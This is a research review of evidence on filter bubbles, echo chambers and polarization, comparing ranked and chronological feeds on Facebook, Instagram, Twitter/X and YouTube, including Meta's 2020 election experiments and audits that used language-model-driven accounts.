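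Bruns still holds this view. In *Hyperconnectivity, Not Isolation* (2026), he blames the growth of conspiracist and hyperpartisan groups on too much connection, which lets committed people build a worldview from selected facts and defend it against constant outside criticism. In *Simple Explanations in a Complex World*, he makes an exception for X under Elon Musk, whom he accuses of suppressing critics and boosting allies to build a "filter bubble". If this is true, Musk is imposing a slant on everyone, which is a different problem from a system that predicts each user's taste.

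Other researchers are less dismissive of echo chambers and filter bubbles. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) found that most results fit the hypothesis that echo chambers contribute to polarisation, although most of the studies were correlational and could not show whether echo chambers cause polarisation or the reverse. *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions* reports that recent reviews treat filter bubbles as dependent on context and as the combined result of personalisation, user behaviour and platform design.

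### Incidental exposure

People who open an app to look at a friend's photos often run into news. Researchers call this incidental exposure. In a 2018 survey analysis cited by Bruns, Fletcher and Nielsen found that people who came across news this way used more online news sources than people who did not use social media.

This is the best evidence that platforms can broaden the range of news people read, but it has limits. People who use social media may already be more curious or spend more time online. Five sources can also share one political outlook, so a count of sources doesn't measure how much opposing news anyone reads.

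Exposure to a wider range of views does not necessarily reduce polarization, either. In the discussion under Sandvig's post, Yotam Shmargad pointed to research on online news consumption by Flaxman, Goel and Rao, which found that online networks both exposed people to diverse perspectives and increased ideological polarization.

### Polarization among people who are seldom online

According to Bruns, Boxell and colleagues reported in 2017 that American polarization grew more between 1996 and 2016 among the groups least likely to use the internet than among those most likely to use it. If social media were the main cause, the people who use it most should have polarized fastest. Older Americans, who spend less time online, also watch more partisan cable news.

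The finding makes it hard to blame the internet for most of the rise in polarization over those twenty years. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because the internet could have polarized the young while something stronger polarized the old. Social media may also affect older people indirectly, through politicians and television programmes that respond to it. Most of the period also came before the ranked feeds now in dispute.

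Comparisons between countries are also evidence against a purely technological explanation of polarization. Over recent decades, affective polarization has fallen in at least five wealthy democracies and risen in others, including the United States, even though the internet spread in all these countries. The rise was steeper where politicians had moved further apart and where the population had become more ethnically diverse, and it was also associated with private 24-hour news channels. With only about a dozen countries to compare, nobody can separate these causes with much confidence.

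Studies that look directly at users lean the other way. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that most articles linked heavier digital media use to more polarization, and that the smaller set of causal studies largely agreed for established democracies. In experiments, showing people opposing views on Twitter increased polarization, while two months of news from the other side on Facebook reduced affective polarization. The user studies and the findings they contrast with can both be true if social media adds to a trend that mostly has other causes.

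### Polarization through contact

Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam agrees with Bruns that mainstream platforms do not isolate people, but thinks they still polarize them. Törnberg's *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022) presents a computer model in which contact with people far away causes polarization through sorting. In sorting, differences that used to cut across party lines, such as religion, taste or region, come to line up with them.

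When people deal mostly with their neighbours, supporters of different parties share local habits. *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (University of Amsterdam, 2022) gives the example of Republicans in Mississippi, who may feel closer to their own state's Democrats than to Texan Republicans. Once people mix nationally, Mississippi Republicans start to think of themselves simply as Republicans, and the local ties that had softened the conflict grow weaker.

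A hypothetical example shows how this can happen without anyone becoming more extreme. Suppose pickup trucks are common in one region and rare in another, among supporters of both parties. Nationally, about half of each party drives one, so what someone drives doesn't help predict their vote. Then people go online and start copying whatever is more common in their own party. If 52% of Republicans and 48% of Democrats happen to drive trucks at first, the gap can widen to 90% and 10%. Half the country still drives trucks, and nobody has changed their mind about taxes or immigration, but driving a truck is now a strong sign of which party someone supports.

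In *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, Hendrix (2022) interviewed Törnberg and asked about Facebook's defence that the evidence for filter bubbles is thin. Törnberg agreed that it is, but argued that platforms could still polarize people in another way. He also suspected that engagement-based ranking worsens polarization by picking out the sharpest disagreements between the parties.

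The model shows that contact with distant people could lead to sorting, not that it did. It also does little to support the case for chronological feeds, because a feed of posts from all over the country, newest first, still puts Republicans in Mississippi in touch with Republicans in Texas.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) later built a small simulated platform for *Can We Fix Social Media?*. Language models played its 500 users, with profiles based on American survey data, and chose what to post and repost and whom to follow. Half of each feed came from followed accounts and half from popular posts by others. Partisan clusters still formed, and the equivalent of about 92% of follows stayed within the user's own political group. Replacing the popular posts with the newest ones spread followers more evenly but did not reduce the clustering, and it strengthened the link between partisanship and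 popularity.

The simulation's result supports the sceptics' claim that people sort themselves into like-minded groups with little help from algorithms. But the simulated users may be more partisan than real ones. On Facebook in 2014, about 23% of users' friends who stated a political leaning were on the opposing side, compared with roughly 8% of follows in the simulation.

### Where the two sides part

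Sceptics and critics disagree about exposure, about attitudes, about how long any effect lasts, and about what happens when a whole platform changes.

Both sides accept that people's networks are politically lopsided, but they disagree about how much ranking adds to the imbalance in what people see. The 2015 study put the effect at about one percentage point in a feed of friends' posts. Later research found marked segregation in political news on Facebook during the 2020 election, but the cause is still disputed. To settle it, researchers need to compare personalised and unpersonalised feeds, including feeds full of strangers' posts.

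Changing what people see in their feeds may not change what they think. In *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (Grossmann, 2023), Princeton political scientist Andrew Guess describes an experiment that cut like-minded content in some Facebook users' feeds by about a third for three months around the 2020 election. Researchers detected no effect on any of eight outcomes, including affective polarization. Sceptics are not surprised, since political news was less than 7% of what users saw, and people also watch television and talk to colleagues. Critics who worry about hostility can accept the result too, because they would expect attitudes to respond to how hostile the posts are, and that may stay the same when the balance between the sides changes.

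Three months is a long time for an experiment, but Guess conceded that some people had been on these platforms for more than a decade before anyone altered their feeds. If ranking has already shaped whom they follow and what they believe, switching it off may reveal little about its earlier effects. Switching it off would also change little if people's own preferences had determined those things all along.

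The largest gap in the evidence concerns the effect of changing the feed across a whole platform. An experiment changes the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else goes on posting for the old ranking. Critics expect a larger effect if every feed changed at once, because writers, politicians and newspapers would adjust what they post. A sceptic would answer that users would still have the same friends and tastes. In Törnberg's models, small changes in how individuals interact can produce results that nobody intended, which suggests that neither side should be too sure.

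## Whether recommender feeds show fewer opposing views

The 2015 Facebook study found that ranking reduced the share of opposing news by about one percentage point, in a feed made up mostly of friends' posts. Researchers have since compared ranked and chronological feeds for millions of Twitter users, tracked political news through the feeds of 208 million Americans on Facebook, and used automated accounts to collect posts from X. On the whole, they have not found that recommender feeds hide opposing views. In late 2024, X's recommender feed showed left-leaning accounts more posts from the right than their chronological feeds did, but showed right-leaning accounts fewer posts from the left.

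The studies measure exposure in different ways, and some of their apparent disagreements come from the measures.

### What amplification does and doesn't measure

The first large comparison of the two kinds of feed counted people. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, defined the reach of a set of tweets as the number of users who saw at least one of them in a day. A user "saw" a tweet if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. They compared the reach in a random group of users with the ranked feed and in another group, a quarter of the size, with the chronological feed:

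amplification = (reach in ranked group ÷ (4 × reach in chronological group) − 1) × 100%

Suppose 1,000 people in the chronological group and 6,000 in the ranked group see a tweet from some party on a given day. The ranked group is about four times as large, so about 4,000 of its members would see one if the feed made no difference. The amplification is the excess over that figure, which is 50%.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used the same word for a type of post's share of the ranked feed divided by its share of the chronological feed, minus one.

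These two measures can give opposite results. In a group of ten users who each read 100 posts a day, two might see 20 posts each from a party in their chronological feeds, while four might see five each in their ranked feeds. Ranking would then double the party's reach, an amplification of 100% by the first measure. But it would halve the number of times users read the party's posts, from 40 to 20, which is −50% by the second.

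An auditor can't use either number to measure exposure to opposing views without knowing the reader's politics. If a platform boosts Conservative politicians in every British feed, Labour voters see more opposing views and Conservative voters see more views they share.

It is harder to separate the effect of reordering followed accounts' posts from the effect of adding strangers' posts. Here is an invented user who reads 50 political posts in each feed:

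| Posts read | Number | From the other side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Recommender feed, followed accounts | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| Recommender feed, added accounts | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Recommender feed, total | 50 | 12 | 24% |

An auditor who compares the whole feeds will report that the recommender amplified opposing posts by 20%. But among posts from accounts this user follows, ranking cut the opposing share from 20% to 8%, and posts from added accounts masked that drop. The even split between followed and added accounts is realistic because it matches the pool of candidate posts that Li and Gao describe for X's 2023 system. To separate the effect of ranking followed accounts from the effect of adding new ones, an auditor has to record whether the user follows each post's author and compare the followed posts separately. Most of the headline figures for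 Twitter and X combine the two effects.

### Twitter before the change of ownership

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of all accounts on the old chronological one. By 2020 this group included nearly two million accounts that were active every day. Huszár and colleagues compared it with a random 4% of accounts with the ranked feed. They looked at tweets from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, between April and August 2020.

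Every major party reached more people in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and some reached over three times as many. If everyone had used chronological feeds, fewer people would therefore probably have seen any politician, including ones they opposed.

In six of the seven countries, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and Britain (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). The exception was Germany, where the difference was not statistically significant. Holding office does not explain the pattern, because the Conservatives governed in Britain but were in opposition in Canada.

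However, Huszár and colleagues found no link between party and amplification when they scored politicians individually. Both results can hold because politicians share audiences. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and each politician reaches 100 people in the chronological feed and 200 in the ranked feed (after adjusting for group size). Each politician's amplification is 100%. In the first party, the two politicians reach the same 100 people chronologically but entirely different people in the ranked feed, so the party's reach grows from 100 people to 400. In the second party, they reach entirely different people chronologically but the same 200 people in the ranked feed, so the party reaches 200 people in both feeds. Ranking quadruples the first party's reach and leaves the second's unchanged, even though all four politicians have the same individual amplification.

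The study found no sign that ranking favoured the extremes. Far-left and far-right parties, such as Germany's Die Linke and AfD or Spain's Vox, generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country. Among American news outlets, however, partisan ones gained more than centrist ones under ratings from the firm AllSides, with the partisan left gaining 12% and the partisan right marginally more. Under ratings from a second firm, Ad Fontes Media, the partisan left gained relatively little (10.5%), so part of the result depends on who labels the outlets.

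This is the strongest comparison of the two feeds on Twitter because the researchers randomly assigned so many people for so long, but it probably understates the difference between the feeds. People with the chronological feed still saw tweets that the people they followed had found in ranked feeds and retweeted, and Twitter still suggested accounts for them to follow. Some people in the ranked group switched to the latest tweets, but the researchers kept them in that group. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter, though they report that the company's internal review suggested no changes.

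A more basic limit of the study as a test for filter bubbles is that it pooled readers of all political views. It therefore shows which politicians gained an audience, but not whether anyone saw fewer opposing views.

### Segregation on Facebook in 2020

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, did take account of readers' politics. With Meta's cooperation, they studied 208 million American adults on Facebook from September 2020 to the end of January 2021. As in the 2015 study, they followed news through stages, comparing the people who could have seen each political news link in their feeds, those who did see it, and those who clicked, liked, commented or shared.

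This design comes closer than the Twitter experiment to isolating the effect of ranking. The first stage contains what a user's friends, pages and groups posted, and the second contains what was left after Facebook ranked those posts. In 2020, posts from strangers did not yet make up much of the feed.

The researchers measured how separate the two audiences were with a segregation index:

segregation = (conservative share of the audience for what the average conservative sees) − (the same share for what the average liberal sees)

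The index is 0 if liberals and conservatives see the same things in the same proportions, and 1 if nothing they see overlaps. If two equally popular websites have audiences that are 80% and 20% conservative, the average conservative's sites have an audience that is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% conservative. For the average liberal the figure is 32%, and the index is the difference, 0.36. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports an index of about 0.35 for the websites that Facebook users saw.

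González-Bailón and colleagues reported that segregation was higher in the news people saw than in the news they could have seen, and higher still in the news they engaged with. Part of the news supply had an almost entirely conservative audience, with no equivalent on the left. That part included most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false.

Only the first of those increases would point to a filter bubble, and it is disputed. Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, objected that this increase appears only when the researchers treat each website as a single source. When they scored each web page separately, segregation was much higher but about the same before and after ranking. Messing has a stake in the argument, having co-written the 2015 study while working at Facebook.

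Ranking can seem to segregate people when it doesn't. Suppose half the political links in people's feeds go to the two websites above and half go to YouTube. Each YouTube video also draws 80% of its audience from one side or the other, but YouTube as a whole draws equally from both. The index is 0.18 when scored by website, because YouTube counts as neutral, and 0.36 when scored by page. If the ranking system then hides all YouTube links, the index by website doubles to 0.36, while the index by page stays the same. Messing suggests that something like this may have happened on Facebook, which had several possible reasons to rank links to sites such as YouTube and Reddit lower.

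González-Bailón and Lazer replied in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), an exchange of letters in *Science*, that the flat average hides effects in both directions. Even when they scored by page, ranking increased segregation in news posted by users and pages but greatly reduced it in news posted in groups. They did not know why. They also found that ranking enlarged the set of stories with an almost wholly conservative audience, whether they scored by website or by page.

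Messing has the better case about ranking's average effect. González-Bailón and colleagues themselves warned that scoring by website understates segregation, and by the better measure ranking added roughly none overall. The reply still matters for anyone who gets political news mainly from pages, because ranking did separate the two sides further for that news.

Whom people followed mattered more than how Facebook ranked posts. Pages and groups were far more politically segregated than friends, and Lazer said in Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says* that they drove much of the overall pattern. Politics influences people's choice of pages and groups more than their choice of friends. This supports the sceptics, but Facebook also recommends pages and groups, and the study took the resulting network as given.

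Most users can see a mix of sources even when the segregation index for political news is high, because links to political news made up only 3.9% of what American users saw. A companion paper, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, covered posts of every kind. Most of what users saw came from like-minded sources, but only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of their content from such sources. Facebook's software scored each user from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and gave each page the average score of its followers, so a cousin's holiday photo counts as like-minded content if the software classifies the cousin as having the same politics as the user.

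### Two feeds from the same person

Outside researchers can study a feed without the platform's help if users install a browser extension, as 806 Twitter users did for an audit by Milli and colleagues in February 2023. The extension copied the top of each person's ranked feed while a screen hid it, and the researchers requested the same person's chronological feed from Twitter at the same moment. Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in random order. Comparing each person's two feeds removes the differences between people that complicate other studies, though the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

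Besides more anger and hostility, the ranked feed contained more partisan tweets (by 0.24 standard deviations), and its tweets left people feeling slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). Participants may have misread their opponents' tweets, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, and the results were similar.

Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed across all topics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less. Re-ranking by stated preference mostly removed tweets from the other political side, so engagement-based ranking was showing people more of that side than they would have chosen themselves. This fits poorly with Pariser's account, in which software narrows what people see when they would otherwise have kept it broad. The pattern may be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast it with research on Facebook by Agan and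 colleagues, who defined the sides by race or religion and found instead that ranking by engagement favoured people's own group more than ranking by stated preference did.

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington team reanalyzed the same data to see which accounts had benefited. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and linked any two people whose feeds showed the same account. They then measured how strongly those links ran within political sides, with 0 meaning no sorting. The chronological feeds scored 0.15 and the ranked feeds 0.06. By this measure, the chronological feeds, which people had assembled themselves, were more sorted by politics than Twitter's ranked feeds.

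Some of the drop in sorting probably comes from Twitter showing many people Elon Musk, which makes the drop less encouraging. Two people who both see Musk count as linked whatever their politics, and Musk, who had recently bought the company, appeared in 179 participants' ranked feeds and 94 participants' chronological ones. The ranked feeds drew on about half as many accounts, 11,800 against 22,900, and showed a few of them to many participants. The *New York Times*, the Associated Press, CNN and the *Washington Post* were among the ten most widely shown accounts in the chronological feeds, but none of them made the top ten in the ranked feeds, where right-wing commentators such as Jack Posobiec took their place.

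Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the Twitter feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Efstratiou and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared once they controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it, and what kind of verification badge it had. The system may therefore have rewarded behaviour that was more common on the right, rather than right-wing politics itself. This distinction matters when judging whether Twitter was biased, but left-leaning users saw more right-wing posts either way. Musk's attention also can't explain the similar advantage in 2020, two years before he bought the company.

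### Automated accounts on YouTube and X

Researchers who can't recruit enough real users can use automated accounts, or "sock puppets". Such an account has no earlier activity and no preferences beyond its instructions, so the researcher knows all the information the platform has collected about it. However, how closely it resembles a real user depends on those instructions.

Early work of this kind focused on YouTube, where people feared a "rabbit hole" leading from mainstream videos to extreme ones. In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues traced YouTube's recommendations from channels of pseudo-intellectual commentary towards the alt-right. Haroon and colleagues later gave automated accounts a left- or right-leaning viewing history and recorded what YouTube suggested next. Both approaches show which paths the system offers, but an account that clicks on whatever comes up is a poor model of a person.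 Other studies, which Milli and colleagues summarise, found that people often reached extreme channels through links on other sites or their own subscriptions, which suggests that much of the traffic came from people already looking for such videos.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from users' own preferences by running accounts in pairs. One account behaved like a real user while the other followed recommendations at random, and the researchers used the difference between them to estimate the recommendations' effect. YouTube has since become harder to study because the company closed the data access that many of these studies relied on.

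Duskin and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on Twitter, where some automated accounts grew their networks using the platform's suggestions of whom to follow and others grew theirs without them. According to a summary by Efstratiou and colleagues, the accounts that grew without the suggestions ended up with more uniform networks.

*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) covers Twitter's main feed around the American midterm elections of November 2022, within weeks of Musk's purchase of the company. Automated accounts logged in every morning and evening for about three weeks and saved the first 50 tweets from both the algorithmic and chronological feeds. The recommender tilted the feed slightly but consistently towards right-leaning authors.

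During the 2024 presidential election, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 accounts for *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024). They gave the accounts political identities by choosing whom each one followed, and analyzed posts from outside that network separately. Right-leaning authors gained the most exposure from these outside posts, which suggests the posts were an important source of the feeds' political tilt.

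While these accounts mostly just scrolled, Morosini and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to control theirs. They wrote 14 personas from census data and the Pew Research Center's categories of American political opinion, then ran 80 accounts for each, 1,120 in all. For 24 days starting on election day in 2024, every account spent four ten-minute sessions a day on X's "For You" feed and four on "Following". The model read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The accounts saw more than 200,000 posts.

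| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

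("Polarizing" posts set social or political groups against each other in moral terms. "Toxic" posts are those that a standard classifier for abusive language scored above 0.5.)

The percentages are relative, so they look larger than the change in the feed. Right-leaning posts started at 14.9% of the feed, so a 23.3% rise took them from about 15 in every 100 posts to about 18.

For left-leaning accounts, the recommender feed increased opposing content by more than a fifth and barely changed like-minded content, which is the opposite of a filter bubble. For right-leaning accounts, it increased like-minded posts by a quarter and reduced opposing posts by 17%, much as Pariser would have predicted. Only some of that narrowing looks personalised. X boosted right-leaning posts by nearly the same amount for both groups, which suggests it favoured them for all users, but it cut left-leaning posts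 only for right-leaning accounts.

Left-leaning accounts also got 80% more toxic posts, while right-leaning accounts saw no increase. This fits the complaint that feeds show people the worst of the other side, although the toxic posts may not all have come from the right.

Morosini and colleagues also varied details that X could see about some accounts, such as declared age, the gender suggested by the name, or location, while keeping the persona's behaviour the same. The average effects were close to zero. Some personas got different content when these details changed, but the differences had no consistent direction.

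The accounts were new, the study ran in the unusually political weeks after an election, and nobody knows how closely GPT-4o's choices resemble a person's. The researchers also told it to react to at least one post in five, far more often than real users do. X's recommendations influenced even the chronological feed used as a baseline, because each account had chosen whom to follow from X's page of suggestions. That may help explain why right-leaning posts outnumbered left-leaning ones by more than two to one in that feed.

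### Why the results differ

Much of the difference in results between platforms comes from where the posts originate. In 2014 and 2020, Facebook mainly ranked posts from friends, pages and groups that the user had picked, and both large studies found that ranking changed the political balance only slightly. X adds posts from strangers, and the balance changes more there. These findings are compatible, but results from one platform can't be applied to the other. Facebook has been adding strangers' posts since 2020, so the earlier results may no longer describe it.

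The direction of the tilt also varies. On Twitter and X, the recommender favoured the right in 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024, under two owners. On Facebook in 2020, it may have favoured the left, since Messing reads the published figures as showing that ranking gave both liberals and conservatives more liberal content. Prediction does not by itself make a feed lean right. A tilt in either direction shows one side more opposing content and the other side less, so a study that averages over all users can find no narrowing even if half of them see fewer opposing views.

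Content that belongs to neither side also causes confusion. In the 2020 Meta experiment, Facebook's recommender feed had larger shares of both like-minded and opposing posts than the chronological feed, and a smaller share from politically mixed sources. Both critics who blame recommender feeds for filter bubbles and sceptics who doubt this can therefore cite the experiment accurately.

All of these results depend on when the data were collected. Morosini and colleagues published in July 2026, but their data come from accounts that used X in November 2024, more than a year before the company released its updated model. X has since reduced the weight of replies too. If arguments brought opposing posts into people's feeds, that change could have reduced the number of opposing posts people see.

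Same-day comparisons also don't measure how the recommender influences whom people follow. To measure that slower effect, researchers have to assign people to one feed or the other and track them for weeks or months.

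## The 2020 chronological feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 American presidential election, Guess and colleagues moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but surveys detected no change in how polarized they were. Sceptics of the filter bubble often cite this result. Critics reply that Meta helped run the study and changed its ranking system partway through, and that the participants had already used the platforms for years.

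### Recruitment and assignment

In August 2020, Meta began placing survey invitations at the top of American adults' feeds. Volunteers agreed to share their activity on the platform, and were also invited to take five surveys and let the researchers track their internet use elsewhere. On Facebook, 193,880 of the 14.6 million users invited (1.3%) consented. The researchers divided the volunteers among several experiments, and the one on chronological feeds had more than 20,000 users on each platform.

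Each participant either kept the usual ranked feed or got one with the newest posts first. The change lasted from 24 September to 23 December, from about six weeks before the election to seven weeks after it. The researchers registered their predictions in advance. According to Iyer, they expected the chronological feed to reduce affective and issue polarization, but also to make people less informed about the campaign and less active in politics.

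The volunteers were unusually heavy users. In a companion experiment, the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American who used it at least monthly. The researchers therefore calculated both unweighted estimates, which describe the participants themselves, and weighted estimates, which give more weight to participants who resemble underrepresented users in traits such as predicted ideology, number of friends and days active. The weighted estimates better represent the platform's users as a whole, but they are less precise because a few participants can strongly influence them.

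### Less time and a different mix of posts

The chronological feed cut time on Facebook by 21% and time on Instagram by about 11%. Dean Eckles, a former Facebook researcher, had predicted 8% for Facebook before seeing the results. Eckles (2023), in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, suggests the decline may have reinforced itself. People who log in less also post less, so they get fewer likes and comments and have less reason to return.

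Some of that time went to other apps. Iyer reports that time spent rose by 36% on TikTok and 20% on YouTube, or about 2.2 and 5.6 hours over the study. The experiment therefore partly measured people leaving one recommender feed for another. Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, similarly notes in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that people who find a feed less engaging might watch cable television instead.

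On Facebook, the chronological feed increased the share of political content by 15.2% and the share from untrustworthy sources by 68.8% in relative terms, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Political posts made up about 13.5% of the ranked feed and posts from untrustworthy sources about 2.6%, so each share rose by only about two percentage points.

These figures are also shares of a feed that people spent less time reading. The average participant took a little under four days to see 1,000 posts in the ranked feed. If the number of posts seen falls in proportion to time spent, the same person would see 790 posts in the chronological feed over the same period.

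| Type of post | Ranked feed, 1,000 posts | Chronological feed, 1,000 posts | Chronological feed, same days (790 posts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 135 | 156 | 123 |
| From untrustworthy sources | 26 | 44 | 35 |

On this assumption, the user sees about 9% fewer political posts in total, even though politics takes up more of the feed. The user still sees about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources.

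Facebook's ranking seems to have reduced political content and content from untrustworthy sources, but increased uncivil content. Eckles had expected the chronological feed to contain more untrustworthy content, because it includes posts that would normally rank too low for anyone to see. On Instagram, political and untrustworthy content also made up a larger share of the chronological feed.

The chronological feed barely changed the balance between like-minded and cross-cutting sources on Facebook. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of the ranked feed and 48.1% of the chronological one, while cross-cutting sources supplied 20.7% and 18.7%. Both feeds had about 2.6 like-minded posts for every cross-cutting one. Posts from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences made up a larger share of the chronological feed.

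These figures cover posts of every kind. Messing points to the study's supplementary results for political posts alone, in which the ranked feed showed people less content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. If Facebook's ranking was creating a filter bubble in late 2020, the chronological feed should have shown them less of this content than the ranked feed did.

### What the surveys could have missed

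On both platforms, Guess and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in affective polarization, issue polarization, knowledge of the election or the news, or reported turnout. The result rules out large effects, but the experiment could have missed small ones.

Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, puts the limit at about 0.03 standard deviations for affective polarization. If the gap between people's feeling thermometer ratings of the two parties had a standard deviation of 30 degrees (an invented figure), 0.03 standard deviations would be just under one degree. Someone who rated their own party 80 and the other party 25 might end up with a gap of 54 instead of 55.

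Eckles thought the experiment was too small to reliably detect the effects he expected, which were all 0.02 standard deviations or less. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance, was at least 0.01 for the survey results. With a standard error of 0.01, researchers would detect a true effect of 0.02 only about half the time, and the effect would have to be about 0.028 for them to detect it 80% of the time.

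In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham notes that affective polarization in the United States rose by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. An effect of 0.03 is less than 3% of that rise. But the experiments changed individual people's feeds for a short time, and he estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger. That would turn an effect just under 0.03 into one of about 0.3 to 0.6, or up to about half of the rise. Cunningham also calls the results consistent with social media having caused the whole rise, but that would require a multiplier above 20.

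He doesn't think it did, partly because polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media appeared. He argues that the experiments were too small to settle the question.

The finding on knowledge is less clear than the one on polarization. The weighted estimate shows no significant change, but among the Facebook participants themselves, the chronological feed lowered news knowledge by 0.035 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.061). Although the drop is tiny, the researchers predicted its direction, and it makes sense if people pick up some news on Facebook and were spending a fifth less time there.

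### Cutting like-minded posts and removing reshares

A chronological feed changes many things at once. Two other experiments from the same project, run over the same three months, each tested a more specific change.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues ran the first of these experiments, published as *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For half of 23,377 users, they lowered the ranking of everything posted by friends, pages and groups on the user's own political side. They included non-political posts because a friend's posts can signal political identity without mentioning politics. They lowered the ranking as far as a pre-test had shown they could without nearly emptying some people's feeds.

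The average participant saw 92 like-minded posts a day, down from 143. Participants also saw about 16 more cross-cutting posts a day, from sources on the other political side, and about 23 more from sources that leaned neither way. The share of uncivil content fell slightly, from 3.15% to 2.81%. Participants partly counteracted the change by becoming more likely to react to or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw and less likely to do so with cross-cutting ones.

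The experiment in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) removed every post that a friend, page or group had reshared. Political news fell from 6.2% of the feed to 2.5%, posts from untrustworthy sources became rarer, and people clicked on partisan news less often. Posts from groups replaced most of the friends' reshares.

| Facebook feed | Like-minded | Cross-cutting | Everything else | Time on Facebook |
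|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | 25.6% | |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 33.2% | −21% |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | 29.2% | −5% |
| Like-minded sources ranked lower | 36.2% | 27.9% | 35.9% | No detectable change |

Neither experiment detected a change in polarization. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight attitudes, and seven of the estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. They say they can rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of the eight. That limit is so high mainly because they measured one effect imprecisely, the effect on how closely people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology. For affective polarization, they could have detected an effect as small as 0.019. They also tested particular groups, such as strong ideologues and people with little political knowledge, and none of the 272 estimates was significant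 after correction.

If removing reshares changed affective polarization at all, it more likely raised it slightly than lowered it. Eckles had guessed that polarization would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, but the interval for the participants runs from −0.005 to +0.030. News knowledge fell among the participants, perhaps by more than in the chronological group, although the researchers were less sure that this would hold for Facebook users in general. Reshares evidently carried a lot of reliable news as well as low-quality content.

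The null results are more convincing together than separately, because the three experiments changed the feed in different ways. Reducing like-minded posts is the most direct test of the echo chamber argument, and it changed the feed's political balance far more than chronological ordering did. A later paper from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), found that removing political advertisements for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on polarization either. But all the experiments took place in the same country, around the same election and in partnership with Meta, so any flaw in those conditions could affect all of them.

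### Meta's role in the research

The lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis plans and the text, and Meta had agreed that it could not block publication. The academics took no money from Meta. The company's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes them as fully independent.

Meta paid for the research, and its employees ran the analyses on raw user data, according to *The 2020 election on Facebook* by CITAP, a research centre that had a researcher on the project. The project appointed Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin to observe the work. In a *Science* article quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but argued that the project should not be a model for others, because the researchers had only "independence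 by permission". He also wrote that outsiders don't know enough about a company's systems to know what to ask for, and that the company has little reason to tell them.

Krause and colleagues, in *Our changing information ecosystem for science and why it matters*, argue that platforms' control of data has held back reliable research on filter bubbles. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, agree that companies have too much power over data but reject Krause and colleagues' claim that the project let Meta control how variables were coded.

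The wider field gives critics some reason for suspicion. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had ties to industry through funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties were undisclosed. The 2020 project did disclose its ties. A more specific complaint is about statistics. Researchers who test many outcomes often set a stricter standard for significance, because some results will look significant by chance. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2020 project did this when testing for harm, whereas Meta's own researchers had used looser standards when reporting benefits such as higher turnout.

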